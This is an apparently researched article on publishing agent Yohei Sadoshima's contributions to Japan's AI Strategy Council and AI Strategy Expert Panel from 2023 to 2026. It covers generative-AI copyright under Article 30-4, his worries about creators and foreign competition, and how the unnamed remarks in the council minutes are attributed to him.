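# Yohei Sadoshima's contributions to Japan's AI Strategy Council

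## The council, Sadoshima's seat on it, and what its minutes can show

Yohei Sadoshima is a Japanese editor and the head of Cork, a Tokyo company that represents manga artists and novelists. In May 2023 he joined the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), a panel of eight outside experts that advised the Japanese government on artificial intelligence. The council focused mainly on generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content. This raised the question of how such systems may use the work of writers and artists. Sadoshima was the only member who made his living from publishing that work.

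### Origin and members

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the council on 9 May 2023, at a meeting with six people in their thirties and forties who worked on AI. Use of ChatGPT was growing fast, along with worries about privacy, copyright and false information. Jiji Press, in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023), reported that Kishida thought much would depend on whether the government could keep pace with the field. The council first met two days later. It was to consider both the promotion of AI and rules for it, according to Jiji Press's *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023), and Kishida wanted its work to feed into the government's basic economic policy, due that June.

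Japan also held the G7 presidency that year. The Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the summary minutes of the first meeting, records that Kishida told the members the presidency called for leadership on common rules for AI. The members' role was to give opinions. A separate AI Strategy Team of officials, under Kishida's adviser Hideki Murai, handled the work between ministries.

The member list from Japan's Cabinet Office, *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*, has eight people, four of them academics. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the council. Yoshihiro Kawahara was a professor in the same faculty, and Arisa Ema, also at Tokyo, worked on AI governance. Shinichi Yamaguchi, of the International University of Japan, spoke mostly about false information online. Atsushi Okada was a lawyer at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto. The other three ran companies. Hiroaki Kitano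 ran Sony Research, Kunihiro Tanaka ran the cloud and data-centre firm Sakura Internet, and Sadoshima ran Cork. Sadoshima was the only member from publishing or manga. The list gives his company post and no creators' association, so he was not there as anyone's delegate.

Sadoshima joined the publisher Kodansha in 2002 and worked on its manga magazine *Weekly Morning*. *Yohei Sadoshima*, a conference profile from ad:tech tokyo, credits him with editing Takehiko Inoue's *Vagabond*, Norifusa Mita's *Dragon Zakura* and Chūya Koyama's *Space Brothers*, among other titles. He left in 2012 to start an agency, Cork, which gives 1 October 2012 as its founding date. *Kodansha Ex-Editor Creates Agency with Sakuran, Space Brothers Authors* (Hodgkins, 2012) reported that three manga artists and three novelists had endorsed the agency before its launch. He still headed it in June 2026, when OSIRO (2026),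 a company that hosted a talk of his, listed copyright management among Cork's services, so he spoke on copyright as someone who manages it for others.

### Article 30-4

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets people use works for data analysis, including AI training, without the owner's permission, as long as they do not aim to "enjoy" the expression in them, as a reader enjoys a novel. It would normally permit a developer to copy a huge, varied collection of text and pictures to train a general-purpose model, if the developer does not intend to reproduce any particular work with it.

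The doubtful cases are closer to the manga trade. A senior intellectual-property official noted in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (2025) that the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, has set out how it thinks the law applies to AI. A summary of its approach, *AIと著作権に関する考え方のポイント*, covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of material. If the set contains only one creator's works, the developer may count as aiming to enjoy the creative expression those works share, in which case Article 30-4 would not apply.

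The summary states this only as a possibility. It is firmer that the provision does not cover further training intended to output the expression of the training works as it stands, or copying that conflicts with the present or future market for a database prepared for data analysis. It separately states that if a model produces something similar to an existing work, a court may infer that the output drew on that work, and the user would then have to show otherwise.

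None of this guidance existed when the council first met. Japan's Cabinet Office's *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) includes a written statement of 21 December 2023 in which the education minister still described the work as in progress. By 22 May 2024, a member was counting it among the past year's achievements, according to Japan's Cabinet Office's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). Any comments Sadoshima made about training in 2023 therefore came before the agency had finished explaining the limits.

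### Remarks without names

The main evidence for what Sadoshima said is the council's summary minutes (議事要旨). They name the ministers and give their statements at length, but list the members' "main opinions" as bullet points without names. Readers therefore have to work out who made each remark, and even when the speaker is certain, they have only an official's selection and paraphrase of what was said.

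The first gap is narrower than it looks, because the order of the bullet points suggests who was speaking. After the chair, the attendance list follows the order of the Japanese syllabary: Ema, Okada, Kawahara, Kitano, Sadoshima, Tanaka, Yamaguchi. The Cabinet Office notes that members gave their views in turn on 11 May 2023, and the bullet points for that meeting fit this order throughout. They begin with responsible development and social values, which is Ema's field. A discussion of statutes and how legislators draft them comes second, in the place of Okada, the lawyer. A plea for Japan to build its own large language model follows in Kawahara's place.

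The next speaker, in Kitano's place on the list, mentions a conference in San Francisco that he is attending that day. The speaker after him talks about creators and their working hours. The one after that worries about Japan's trade deficit in digital services and says he took a company public 18 years earlier. He cannot be Sadoshima, whose company was ten years old, and he speaks where the list puts Tanaka. A remark about fake news follows in Yamaguchi's place, and then a general summing-up that suits the chair. The remark on creators is therefore in the only place left for Sadoshima, who was also the only member who worked with creators for a living.

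Subject matter alone would have been a poor guide, because on the same morning the speaker in Tanaka's place praised Japan's creators and the closing speaker mentioned their rights.

The Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), which covers the meeting of 26 May, helps check whether the order of remarks indicates who spoke. Three speakers refer back to what they said last time: one on the false choice between binding law and voluntary rules, one on Japan's lag in generative AI, and one on the spread of deepfakes. Each reference matches a remark from the first meeting in the same member's place in the order. Three such matches would be unlikely if the order were arbitrary. Kitano missed the session with ministers and joined only the members' discussion afterwards, so Sadoshima's place that day comes directly after Kawahara's.

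### Where the order slips

The bullet points in the minutes do not match speakers one to one. In Japan's Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), several consecutive bullets on computing power, hiring from abroad and basic research clearly belong together, at Kitano's place in the order. The bullets follow that order well for the 4 August meeting, although everything members said on the first agenda item is withheld from the minutes.

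The Japanese Cabinet Office's minutes of the 26 June meeting, *第3回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), are harder to divide among speakers. They list six remarks for seven members present, so at least one member either didn't speak or was left out of the summary. Counting back from the chair, whose remark comes last, gives Sadoshima the fourth remark, about creators and copyright. The fifth, in Tanaka's place, is about disputes between people who use AI and the artists who made the original pictures. Tanaka probably made it, but the layout doesn't rule out one person having made both remarks.

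The speaking order changed completely on 8 September 2023. Judging by the subjects in the *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) from Japan's Cabinet Office, the members spoke roughly from the bottom of the list to the top, with transparency and disinformation (Yamaguchi) first and international bodies (Ema) near the end. The reversal was not exact, because the lawyer seems to have spoken before Kawahara. A remark about people who fear public attack for using AI falls between the apparent places of Tanaka and Okada, which is about where Sadoshima should be. But this order depends on first identifying the neighbouring speakers by their subjects, so position adds much less evidence than it does in May. Later in the same meeting, somebody asked to see the council's own papers redone with AI. It could have been Sadoshima, but that round has only five bullet points and no visible order, so the minutes don't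 show who spoke.

Smaller changes disrupt the speaking order less. The Cabinet Office's *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) records Ema speaking near the end instead of first on 7 November. The seventh set of minutes suggests that Ema and Tanaka spoke last on 21 December. The speakers next to Sadoshima changed each time, but he kept his place relative to the rest.

Two grades are enough to sort the remarks that one can attribute by position:

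- **Position and content agree.** The remark falls where the speaking order puts Sadoshima, and its subject fits his work. The remark on creators of 11 May 2023 is the model case.
- **Position only.** The order points to him, but the subject could be anyone's. In the second round on 7 November 2023, a remark about how few Japanese companies had really improved their work with AI comes between Kawahara's place and Tanaka's. Nothing in it suggests an editor or an agent.

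A remark earns neither grade if its subject fits Sadoshima but its place in the order does not support the attribution. The Cabinet Office's minutes of 22 May 2024 contain one such remark, a comment about anxious creators. It appears first, where the member list would never place him. Six members besides the chair attended, and the other five sets of remarks fit the other five members, so elimination points to Sadoshima. However, every step of that elimination relies on subject matter, so it is not evidence from position.

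Among the meetings whose minutes don't name the speakers, remarks are easiest to attribute for the last one in the record, held on 2 June 2025. The Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) puts each speaker's remarks under a separate heading, "member". Five members attended and there are five blocks of remarks. The third, on the entertainment industry, is in Sadoshima's place in the order.

### Attendance and papers

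Sadoshima attended all eleven meetings in the table. The last column matters for attribution, since an absence moves everyone after it up a place.

| Meeting | Date | Sadoshima | Absent from the original eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council 1 | 11 May 2023 | Present | None |
| Council 2 | 26 May 2023 | Present | Kitano (session with ministers only) |
| Council 3 | 26 June 2023 | Present | Yamaguchi |
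| Council 4 | 4 August 2023 | Present | None |
| Council 5 | 8 September 2023 | Present | Kitano |
| Council 6 | 7 November 2023 | Present | Kitano |
| Council 7 | 21 December 2023 | Present | None |
| Council 9 | 22 May 2024 | Present | Kitano |
| Council 14 | 2 June 2025 | Present | Ema, Kitano, Tanaka |
| Expert Panel 1 | 19 September 2025 | Online | None |
| Expert Panel 2 | 4 November 2025 | Online | None |

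The table leaves out the council's eighth meeting and its tenth to thirteenth. Sadoshima is on the member lists from Japan's Cabinet Office for the eighth (*AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*) and the tenth (*AI戦略会議 構成員名簿*), but these lists don't show who attended. The eighth meeting was probably a written procedure, so the members may not have gathered for it. In May 2024 the science and technology minister, Sanae Takaichi, thanked them for approving guidelines for AI businesses by written procedure the month before.

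A signed paper would show Sadoshima's views directly, but the document lists for meetings 1 to 7, 9 and 14 contain none by him. This shouldn't be given too much weight, because members filed papers at only two of those nine meetings. On 22 May 2024, Tanaka and Matsuo each presented one. On 26 May 2023, when the council settled its tentative summary of issues, six of the eight members filed papers, and only Sadoshima and Kitano did not. Sadoshima's views from that meeting survive only in bullet points that don't name the speaker.

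### From the council to the Expert Panel

Parliament passed Japan's AI Act on 28 May 2025. Five days later, at the council's fourteenth meeting, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba said the government would set up an AI Strategy Headquarters and a new expert body under the Act by the autumn. He asked the members to continue helping there, according to the Cabinet Office, but did not explicitly say that the council would end.

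The headquarters, a body of ministers, first met on 12 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部 （第１回） 議事概要* (2025). The AI Strategy Expert Panel (人工知能戦略専門調査会), which took over the council's role, first met a week later, with sixteen members, including all eight from the council. They elected Matsuo as chair. The minister for AI strategy, Minoru Kiuchi, welcomed the many members continuing from the council or a study group on AI regulation, and asked for their views on the basic plan that the Act requires. Sadoshima also joined the panel's second meeting online, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回） 議事概要* (2025).

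The minutes of the new body's first meeting name each speaker above a summary of their remarks, which makes it much easier to tell who said what. The Cabinet Office summarizes Sadoshima as saying that established creators fear infringement and that newer ones who use AI hold work back for fear of criticism. The unnamed remarks attributed to him had raised the same worries since 2023, which supports those attributions. Tanaka also spoke about copyright infringement by generative AI at the meeting, so an unnamed remark about copyright is not necessarily Sadoshima's.

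## The two meetings of May 2023 and the tentative summary of issues

The council first met on 11 May 2023 and agreed its first document on 26 May. One remark in the minutes of the first meeting and three in those of the second can be attributed to Sadoshima by both position and content. The speaker after him on 26 May, in Tanaka's position, further supports the attribution by returning to the idea of AI trained on Japanese works and crediting it to someone he has just heard.

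### 11 May: shorter hours, for everyone

The first meeting lasted forty minutes. Officials had put copyright on the agenda before any member spoke. Their issues paper, *AIを巡る主な論点* (2023), included the question of whether AI threatened intellectual property and gave the example of a system whose output resembles its original data.

Sadoshima talked instead about creators' work. According to the summary by Japan's Cabinet Office, he said that AI could not yet make anything that would replace a creator, but that it already helped creators greatly by sharply cutting their working hours and giving them far more scope to try things out. He could not tell whether Japanese creators would work better with the new tools or whether people in other countries, who had the same tools, would suddenly overtake them. The summary records no request from him to the government, and his contribution is the only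 one from that day with just one bullet point.

He gave no figures, and the savings in 2023 were probably uneven. Dialogue was one source of savings. Morrissy (2023) reported in *Shonen Jump+ Editors Co-Develop AI Tool For Manga Writing* that two editors at the online manga magazine *Shonen Jump+* had announced a ChatGPT-based tool that same week, which they had helped to develop. The tool suggests titles and names, and it shortens lines to fit speech bubbles, a job that often takes several rounds of editing.

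AI took longer to become practical for backgrounds, so Sadoshima's description fits them better in 2025 than in 2023. Takahiro Ozawa, who handles scripts and direction for the two-person manga team Ume, began using the image generator Midjourney in 2022, according to his slides, *漫画制作における生成AI活用の現状* (2024). In a column for the computing magazine 情報処理 (2025), he recalled that until about a year earlier he had needed to search through masses of generated pictures for one he could use. By the time of the column, he could specify the angle he wanted, and when things went well, the work took a few minutes instead of several hours.

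Sadoshima was not alone at the time in thinking that AI helps creators without replacing them. In *Now is the TIME to make mangas with AIs*, rootport (2023), who made the manga *Cyberpunk: Peach John* with AI, expected the best results to come from people and machines working together. The view looks less convincing now. In *デジタル化に伴う漫画業界の変化*, Yasui and Oki (2025), two students at Doshisha University, mention an entirely AI-generated adult manga that has sold well. That is one title in one genre, but Sadoshima had said only that AI could "not yet" replace creators.

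### Where authorship begins

On 26 May he turned to copyright, which he expected generative AI to change considerably. AI sometimes supports a creator and sometimes produces the content alone, and he thought it would be very hard to decide where between these two cases copyright begins.

A manga artist might write a page's dialogue, lay out its panels and draw its two characters, but use an AI model to generate the street behind them. Another person might type "two detectives argue in the rain" and publish the resulting page unchanged.

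Two weeks later, the government's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters set out the relevant test in *知的財産推進計画2023* (2023). A model's output counts as a copyright work if the user had a creative intention and made a creative contribution. A simple instruction is not enough. Under that test, the detective page is probably not a work, so nobody would own copyright in it.

The artist clearly has copyright in her dialogue and her characters on the other page. Her claim to the street is less clear. If she asked for "a street" and used the result unchanged, other people may be free to copy the street by itself, though not the rest of the page. She has a better claim if she specified the view in detail and then redrew the shopfronts by hand.

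Some tools make even this division difficult. Daichi Hiruma's Mazin Studio, which he describes in *文章をマンガに自動変換するAIサービスの開発*, refines a person's rough sketch and character designs into finished art over repeated rounds of generation. He estimates that this takes 40 to 70 per cent of the effort of drawing by hand. The sketch is the artist's own, but nobody can identify which parts of the finished picture came only from the model.

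Even if someone owns the detective page, it could infringe an existing manga if it resembled that manga and drew on it. The headquarters applies the same test to generated pictures as to any others.

A government briefing from March 2023, *ＡＩ生成物と著作権について* (2023), cites a 2017 report that had already left for further study the question of how much human contribution copyright protection requires. Sadoshima argued that copyright protects what people now call creativity and that AI may change what they mean by the word, so the long-run dispute will be over what a work is. The minutes don't record how he expected the meaning to change. The direction matters because many more AI-assisted pages would qualify for protection if choosing and directing came to count as creative in themselves.

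### A balanced law that people may misread

According to the summary by Japan's Cabinet Office, Sadoshima called the existing law very well balanced because it supported innovation in AI and protected creators' rights. He worried, however, about who would understand it.

Sadoshima said that manga artists and novelists own the copyright in their work, but companies run the business side and have legal departments that know the rules. Cork is one such company, and it also runs creators' social media and merchandise, according to the Government of Japan's *Generative AI and Manga* (2024), a magazine feature on Sadoshima. He expected more individuals to publish without a company behind them. He thought few of them would learn copyright properly, and some would allege infringement on social media where there was none. He wanted people to know the law better so that they could avoid needless disputes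 and make good work with AI's help.

This is plausible, but he gave no example, and in May 2023 it was not always clear which complaints were mistaken. The Agency for Cultural Affairs had published a first interpretation of the law on AI only on 15 May, according to the *Japan* entry in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital policy. The Agency explained its view of models further trained on a single creator's works later. An artist who objected to that kind of training in the spring of 2023 might have had a good case.

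The remark also covers only part of the problem. People without a legal department can infringe someone else's rights by accident too, or fail to notice when someone infringes theirs.

### Foreign firms and Japanese works

His third remark gave a more definite form to the question he had left open on 11 May. Japan leads the world in several kinds of content, he said, and for that very reason it takes great care over its existing creators when it trains AI. Foreign AI companies might meanwhile train on far more Japanese work and be first to make content with the same strengths. Japan's industry could then lose its lead. (A later remark about Chinese manga software returns to foreign competition.)

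This is slightly at odds with his praise for the law. If Japanese developers were holding back despite the freedom Article 30-4 gives them, the reason was presumably custom or fear for their reputation, and changing the statute would do little about either.

Okada feared much the same outcome for a different reason. In his paper for the meeting, he called copyright law sound in principle but asked whether it was achieving its purpose. People called Japan a "machine learning paradise", but the result might be that foreign AI companies grew while Japan's content industry suffered. The difference matters for policy because there is an argument for narrowing generous rules if they are helping foreign firms at Japan's expense, but narrower rules would make things worse if the problem is that Japanese developers are too cautious.

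### How the members made the document

Work on the tentative summary of issues (暫定的な論点整理) began before 26 May. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the AI Strategy Team, a group of officials, had AI and copyright on its agenda on 15 May, along with preparation of the council's summary. The council members write in the summary that they compiled it after intensive discussions with that team. The council's minutes do not cover those discussions, so any part Sadoshima took in them is unknown.

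When the second meeting opened at five in the afternoon, the members already had a full draft, a digest and an English translation of the digest. Ema, Okada, Kawahara, Tanaka, Yamaguchi and Matsuo had also submitted papers, but Sadoshima had not. The members commented on the draft for an hour with ministers present. From 18:20 to 20:20 the members, now joined by Kitano, met alone, revised the wording and agreed on the final version. The minutes describe this session in one sentence and don't list the changes.

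Okada's paper shows how much the minutes can leave out. He submitted the "paradise" passage in writing, but the minutes reduce the point to a question about whether the law is having its intended effect. Without the paper, nobody could tell what worried him. The minutes may leave out as much of what Sadoshima said, since his remarks survive only in summary.

### Creators in the tentative summary

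The main text is thirteen pages long and covers risks, the use of AI and Japan's capacity to develop it. Copyright infringement is the sixth of seven risks, after education and before unemployment, and takes up two short paragraphs.

In the first paragraph, the members note the concern that generative AI will produce works similar to existing ones. They warn that individual rights holders could face many infringements and find the disputes hard to resolve. They add that some people use generative AI to produce videos more efficiently, and they call protecting and using creators' rights an important issue.

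According to the second paragraph, the government should first explain existing copyright law carefully. Then, with experts, it should work out when AI output counts as a work, when using that output infringes copyright, and when training on works unfairly harms rights holders. The last question is close to a limit already in Article 30-4, which does not permit uses that unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

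In discussing unemployment, the members mention the fear that creative jobs will disappear too. They name content, along with manufacturing, food culture and basic science, as a field where Japan could lead the world by combining its strengths with AI. They want public bodies to open their data to Japanese developers, with due regard for copyright. Manga comes up only in the introduction, where Doraemon and Astro Boy illustrate the country's friendly image of robots.

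The digest omits nearly all of this. Its English version, the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, gives copyright a four-word heading with no text beneath it.

| Sadoshima's remark | Tentative summary of issues | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves creators time | Gives video production as an example of greater efficiency | Agreement |
| AI cannot yet replace creators | Records a fear of job losses in creative work | Difference in emphasis |
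| Creators abroad may overtake Japan's | Names content as a field where Japan could lead | Difference: more hopeful |
| It is hard to decide where copyright begins | Asks experts to work out when AI output is a work | Agreement |
| The meaning of creativity may change | Nothing | Silence |
| Current law is well balanced | No verdict; explain the law first, then consider what else to do | Partial agreement |
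| People may allege infringement where there is none | Warns of many infringement cases | Same remedy, opposite worry |
| Care for creators may let foreign firms train on Japanese works first | Nothing | Silence |

The row on false allegations shows the sharpest contrast. Sadoshima and the final text both call for better public knowledge of copyright, but he was concerned about creators who complain without cause, while the text describes rights holders who face too many real infringements to pursue. The final text omits his most distinctive points, on creativity and on foreign training.

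### Whether he shaped the wording

The similarity between Sadoshima's remark and the text does not prove that his remark led to the wording, and there are good reasons to look for another source. The call to explain existing law first follows a rule that the members apply to every risk, which is to make current law widely known at once where it can deal with the problem. Kazuo Yana, the vice-minister of education, also made almost the same commitment at the end of the session with ministers, saying that his ministry would explain the copyright system carefully, mindful of creators' worries, and then sort out the issues with experts. He was probably reading a prepared statement, in which case officials had settled on this approach before Sadoshima spoke that day.

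The warning about infringement may be just as old. *Japanese AI experts raise concern over bots trained on copyrighted material*, a news report on the draft of 26 May, quotes the phrase "a large number of copyright infringement cases". If the reporter worked from the draft rather than the agreed text, the warning predates the closed session. The report is a weak source, though. It also says the experts urged caution over training on illegally obtained information, which is not in the final version.

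Ema's paper also listed copyright among the issues that generative AI makes more pressing, and Okada devoted a section to it. Sadoshima could still have influenced the text in the earlier discussions with officials or during the two hours of closed discussion, but no public record shows that he did. He was one of the eight members who agreed on the final version, including the parts that differ from what he had said.

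The Cabinet Office reported the outcome to the AI Strategy Team on 29 May, according to its minutes. Kishida had asked for the council's work to be used in the government's annual innovation strategy. On 1 June, The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan to promote use of generative AI while addressing risks* (2023) reported that a draft of that strategy combined support for generative AI with measures against copyright infringement and leaks of confidential information.

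## His remarks from June 2023 onward: online attacks, guidance and foreign competition

After May 2023, Sadoshima spoke less about what AI could do for creators and more about what kept creators and Japanese developers from using it. The table lists eleven remarks and the reasons for attributing each to him.

| Date | Subject | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2023 | Confusion over copyright; attacks on artists who use AI | Position and content |
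| 4 August 2023 | Introductions between AI specialists and industry; guidance for developers | Position and content |
| 8 September 2023 | Fear of a backlash; simple guidance | Position only, and weak |
| 7 November 2023 | Chinese manga software | Position and content |
| 7 November 2023 | Training people to use AI | Position only |
| 21 December 2023 | Japan as an entertainment power | Position and content |
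| 22 May 2024 | Anxious creators | Elimination by subject, so neither grade |
| 2 June 2025 | Labour shortage, fine-tuning, foreign tools | Position and content |
| 19 September 2025 | Payment to rights holders, a licensing platform | Named |
| 4 November 2025 | American and Chinese AI content | Named |
| 9 April 2026 | Creators who work mainly with AI | Named |

### Three stages of copyright

At the meeting on 26 June 2023, officials reported on the government's new intellectual property plan. They divided copyright questions about AI into three stages: training a model, generating output with it, and using that output. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, Sadoshima thought this was a very good division, but he said that many creators protested about the three stages as if they were one.

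Suppose a company trains a model on an illustrator's pictures. Article 30-4 normally allows that, even if she dislikes it. A stranger asks the model for a fox in a raincoat and gets an image very close to one of her characters. If the image drew on her work, it may be a copy, though he may be free to make one for his own private use. That exception no longer applies once he prints the fox on T-shirts and sells them. But if his fox doesn't resemble anything she has drawn, he probably hasn't infringed her copyright, even though the model was trained on her pictures.

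Sadoshima worried about people in that last position. He said that some who had done well with AI on social media faced persistent accusations of plagiarism, and he asked how creators could become secure enough to publish work made with AI.

He seems to have assumed that a better grasp of the three stages would calm things down. It might do so among accusers who believe that AI pictures are illegal, but an artist who knows the law and thinks it unfair would go on objecting. He did not say how many critics fell into each group. The government was already teaching the subject. Yana, the vice-minister of education, told the same meeting that about 9,000 people had watched an online seminar on AI and copyright the week before.

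### Guidance for developers and users

In August he said the important question for the content industry was how fine-tuned models would come about. Start-up founders and investors had gradually got better at finding each other, but AI specialists had almost nowhere to meet the right people in the industries that needed such models. He thought Japan was bound to lose to the United States on large models, so he wanted a system for introducing AI specialists to people in those industries.

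He also spoke that day about developers' doubts. Not every creator welcomed AI, and Japan's Cabinet Office summarizes him as saying that developers had begun to wonder whether their work was right and to hesitate over what they could train on. He asked for guidelines that would let them work freely.

The two points are more closely connected than they appear in the summary. The official guidance on fine-tuning had not yet come out, so a developer who chose one artist's pages on his own initiative had good reason to hesitate. If he had met the artist or her agent first, he could have asked for permission, which would have removed much of the doubt.

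On 8 September, a speaker only weakly identifiable as Sadoshima made a similar case for users. The speaker said that many people in industries facing great change wanted to use AI but did not dare, because they expected a public attack online if they published anything made with it. The speaker added that simple guidelines listing safe uses would help them more than regulation would, since they could point critics to the guidelines. Japan's Cabinet Office gives no example of an industry, and the remark does not mention creators.

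Sadoshima was commenting on planned guidelines for AI businesses. The two ministries responsible intended them for companies that develop, provide or use AI, so they were poorly suited to reassuring a nervous illustrator. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the version that members approved in April 2024 consisted of seven documents. One was a checklist, which was closer to what Sadoshima had wanted.

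### Manga software from China

On 7 November 2023, Sadoshima said that Chinese companies with AI manga software had been contacting him to ask whether he would make manga with it and publish the results. He had tried the software and found that someone who could not draw at all could now produce a reasonable manga. The companies' only remaining problem, he said, was marketing.

Sadoshima thought other countries might well train freely on Japanese manga. He also thought that too much concern for protecting creators in Japan could hold back the training of domestic content models, and that Japanese people might end up making their own content with Chinese tools. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, he said he did not know the solution, but that Japan had to decide what rules to follow while companies abroad did as they liked.

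Sadoshima's record as an editor makes him a good judge of whether a manga is passable, and the companies evidently thought Japanese readers were worth reaching. But the evidence is only his own trial of products that the minutes do not name. He said that foreign developers could train on Japanese manga, not that these companies had done so. Nobody has managed to market the software, so it has not displaced anyone yet.

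In the second round of the same meeting, the speaker in his place complained that the council discussed AI without discussing how to train the people who would use it. He had heard of American projects that improved the work of several hundred people at a time and knew of no Japanese equivalent. He expected the training to be quite different from classroom study.

Sadoshima was more optimistic on 21 December, at a meeting the prime minister attended. He described AI as very important if Japan was to remain an entertainment power, and called the draft guidelines for AI businesses well balanced, with consideration for creators, engineers and users. He said that making things would become so much easier that anyone with a good idea could be a creator, and that Japanese people, surrounded by so many kinds of entertainment, had more aptitude for this than anyone else in the world. He wanted the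 council to discuss a strategy for it in 2024, according to the Cabinet Office.

This partly answers a question he left open in May, when he said AI might change what people mean by creativity. He apparently expected ideas to count for more and execution for less. Copyright would suit that change poorly because it protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Someone who supplied only the idea could be a creator in Sadoshima's sense but hold no copyright.

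### Anxious creators

The council spent much of 2024 on regulation instead. A remark from 22 May, probably Sadoshima's, is also more cautious than the December one. The speaker said that AI had hardly appeared in creative work so far, and that it was good enough for amateurs but professional creators would not use it for some time. He expected suitable tools to follow as the rules took shape and more companies entered the field.

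Established creators were meanwhile very uneasy about AI, and their comments spread widely. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the speaker concluded that these creators needed to hear clearly what new possibilities AI offered them and how it would spread with their rights protected. This makes some tactical sense, since a popular artist who denounces AI can turn many readers against it. It is also a kinder view of the critics than Sadoshima expressed in May 2023, when he worried about people alleging infringement where there was none.

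The council's eighth and tenth meetings, on 19 April and 19 July 2024, were exchanges of papers with no recorded discussion, as the Cabinet Office's *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024) shows for the tenth. Sadoshima is not on the attendance list in the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) for 2 August 2024, when the council first met jointly with its study group on AI regulation. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) and *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) record his attendance at two later joint meetings, on 26 December 2024 and 4 February 2025, which the table does not cover. Cabinet Office records show that he also joined the study group's own session earlier on the morning of 26 December.

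### The long statement of June 2025

On 2 June 2025 Sadoshima returned to working hours, which he had discussed at the first meeting. He said that entertainment was about to become a large export industry for Japan, but that it was badly short of people and its workers' hours were too long. He saw AI as the solution, and said many creators rejected it because they did not understand it well enough.

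He did not put all the blame on creators, though. From his experience in the trade, he said that AI still fell well short of the accuracy and stability professionals need. He added that the rules on copyright and other rights had not caught up, which made creators anxious. He also said that Japanese manga and anime depend on very fine technique, which nobody had yet properly taught a model through fine-tuning, so creators did not want to give up quality for speed.

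Foreign competitors had fewer scruples about AI. In South Korea, companies rather than individuals make webtoons (comics designed for phones), and Sadoshima thought this was why the Koreans had adopted AI so readily. China and the United States were quickly training models on Japanese manga and anime. If Japan did nothing, foreign tools with a vague approach to rights might take over the market.

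According to Japan's Cabinet Office, Sadoshima wanted the economy and education ministries, among others, to work together on guidelines on rights and a shared store of training data, so that people in the industry could lead the fine-tuning while rights were protected. He also wanted them to educate creators. He still considered the freedom to train very important for AI, but pointed out that foreign companies had it too. He therefore thought that getting Japanese AI companies to train on Japanese content was urgent, and as important as exporting the content.

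Matsuo took up the proposal in his closing summary but spoke of "strict" rules on rights, a word that does not appear in the summary of Sadoshima's remarks.

### Remarks under his own name

On 19 September 2025, at the Expert Panel's first meeting, Sadoshima argued that Japan could produce the strongest AI creators in the world because of its culture of *dōjin*, self-published work that often borrows characters from existing manga and anime. He also asked for openness about what models had been trained on and for a way to pay rights holders.

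Sadoshima imagined a platform modelled on JASRAC, the society that licenses music in Japan on behalf of songwriters and publishers. It would clear rights in one place for training, generation and distribution, the three stages he had found creators were mixing up in 2023. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, he also proposed that Japan compete with small models specialised in particular cultures and industries, and leave giant models to the United States and China.

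The comparison with music only partly holds. A café or broadcaster can report which songs it played, but it is much harder to identify which of several million drawings contributed to a generated picture. The minutes do not indicate how he would have divided the money.

By 4 November he had become impatient with his own industry. He saw many apparent infringements in the content business, but Japanese publishers, film companies and game companies had only raised the issue. Meanwhile, many American AI companies seemed to be shaping the rules through court cases and other means. He said private companies would not catch up in time, so the state had to consider how to deal with AI content from the United States and China.

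At the end of the meeting, Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that Japan should consider how to deal with developments abroad on copyright, because the private sector could not handle the problem alone. She was very probably responding to Sadoshima, since no other member's recorded remarks that day make this argument. Japan's Cabinet Office records no specific commitment from her.

He is not on the attendance list for the panel's third meeting, on 5 December. At the fourth, on 9 April 2026, the members discussed revising the government's basic plan for AI, and Sadoshima spoke almost entirely about "AI creators". He said that people abroad who worked only with AI were growing fast on social media, while those in Japan risked criticism whenever they published. He called this a long-term problem and said Japan needed to think about AI creators' rights and freedom to work alongside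 the copyright of established creators.

He also worried about foreign platforms, which already collected much of the revenue from Japanese manga and video, kept most of the profit and returned little to creators. He thought the same could happen with AI creators, and that the best of them might leave for foreign companies. Japan's Cabinet Office summarizes him as asking who would think about this problem, since it fell outside the debates about protecting copyright from AI and about developing AI.

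He did not say which rights he meant. Creators who do little more than type instructions may own very little of what they publish, so much still depends on where authorship begins, a question he had raised in May 2023.

### Was the restraint social or legal?

Sadoshima had called the copyright law well balanced in May 2023. If he still believed that in the autumn, the restraint he described came mostly from artists' fear of other people's anger and developers' fear of upsetting artists, rather than from the law. This is an inference, since he never drew the distinction himself, but it would explain why he kept asking for guidance. An artist who can already publish legally gains little from a new law, but a government document might help her if strangers accuse her of stealing.

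The inference fits 2023 better than 2025. Even in August 2023, some of the developers' hesitation had a legal basis, because of the uncertainty over fine-tuning. In June 2025 he named unfinished rules on rights as the first reason for creators' anxiety, and three months later he wanted disclosure and payment, neither of which Article 30-4 requires. He still defended permission to train in June 2025, so he had probably come to think it was right but not enough, though he may have changed his mind about the law.

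Later events also cast some doubt on guidance as a remedy. The Agency for Cultural Affairs had set out its approach by the spring of 2024, and at a meeting in September 2025 the head of the government's intellectual property office also listed a checklist, a consultation desk and money to support litigation. Yet Sadoshima said at that meeting that AI creators were still holding work back, and he described much the same fear the following April.

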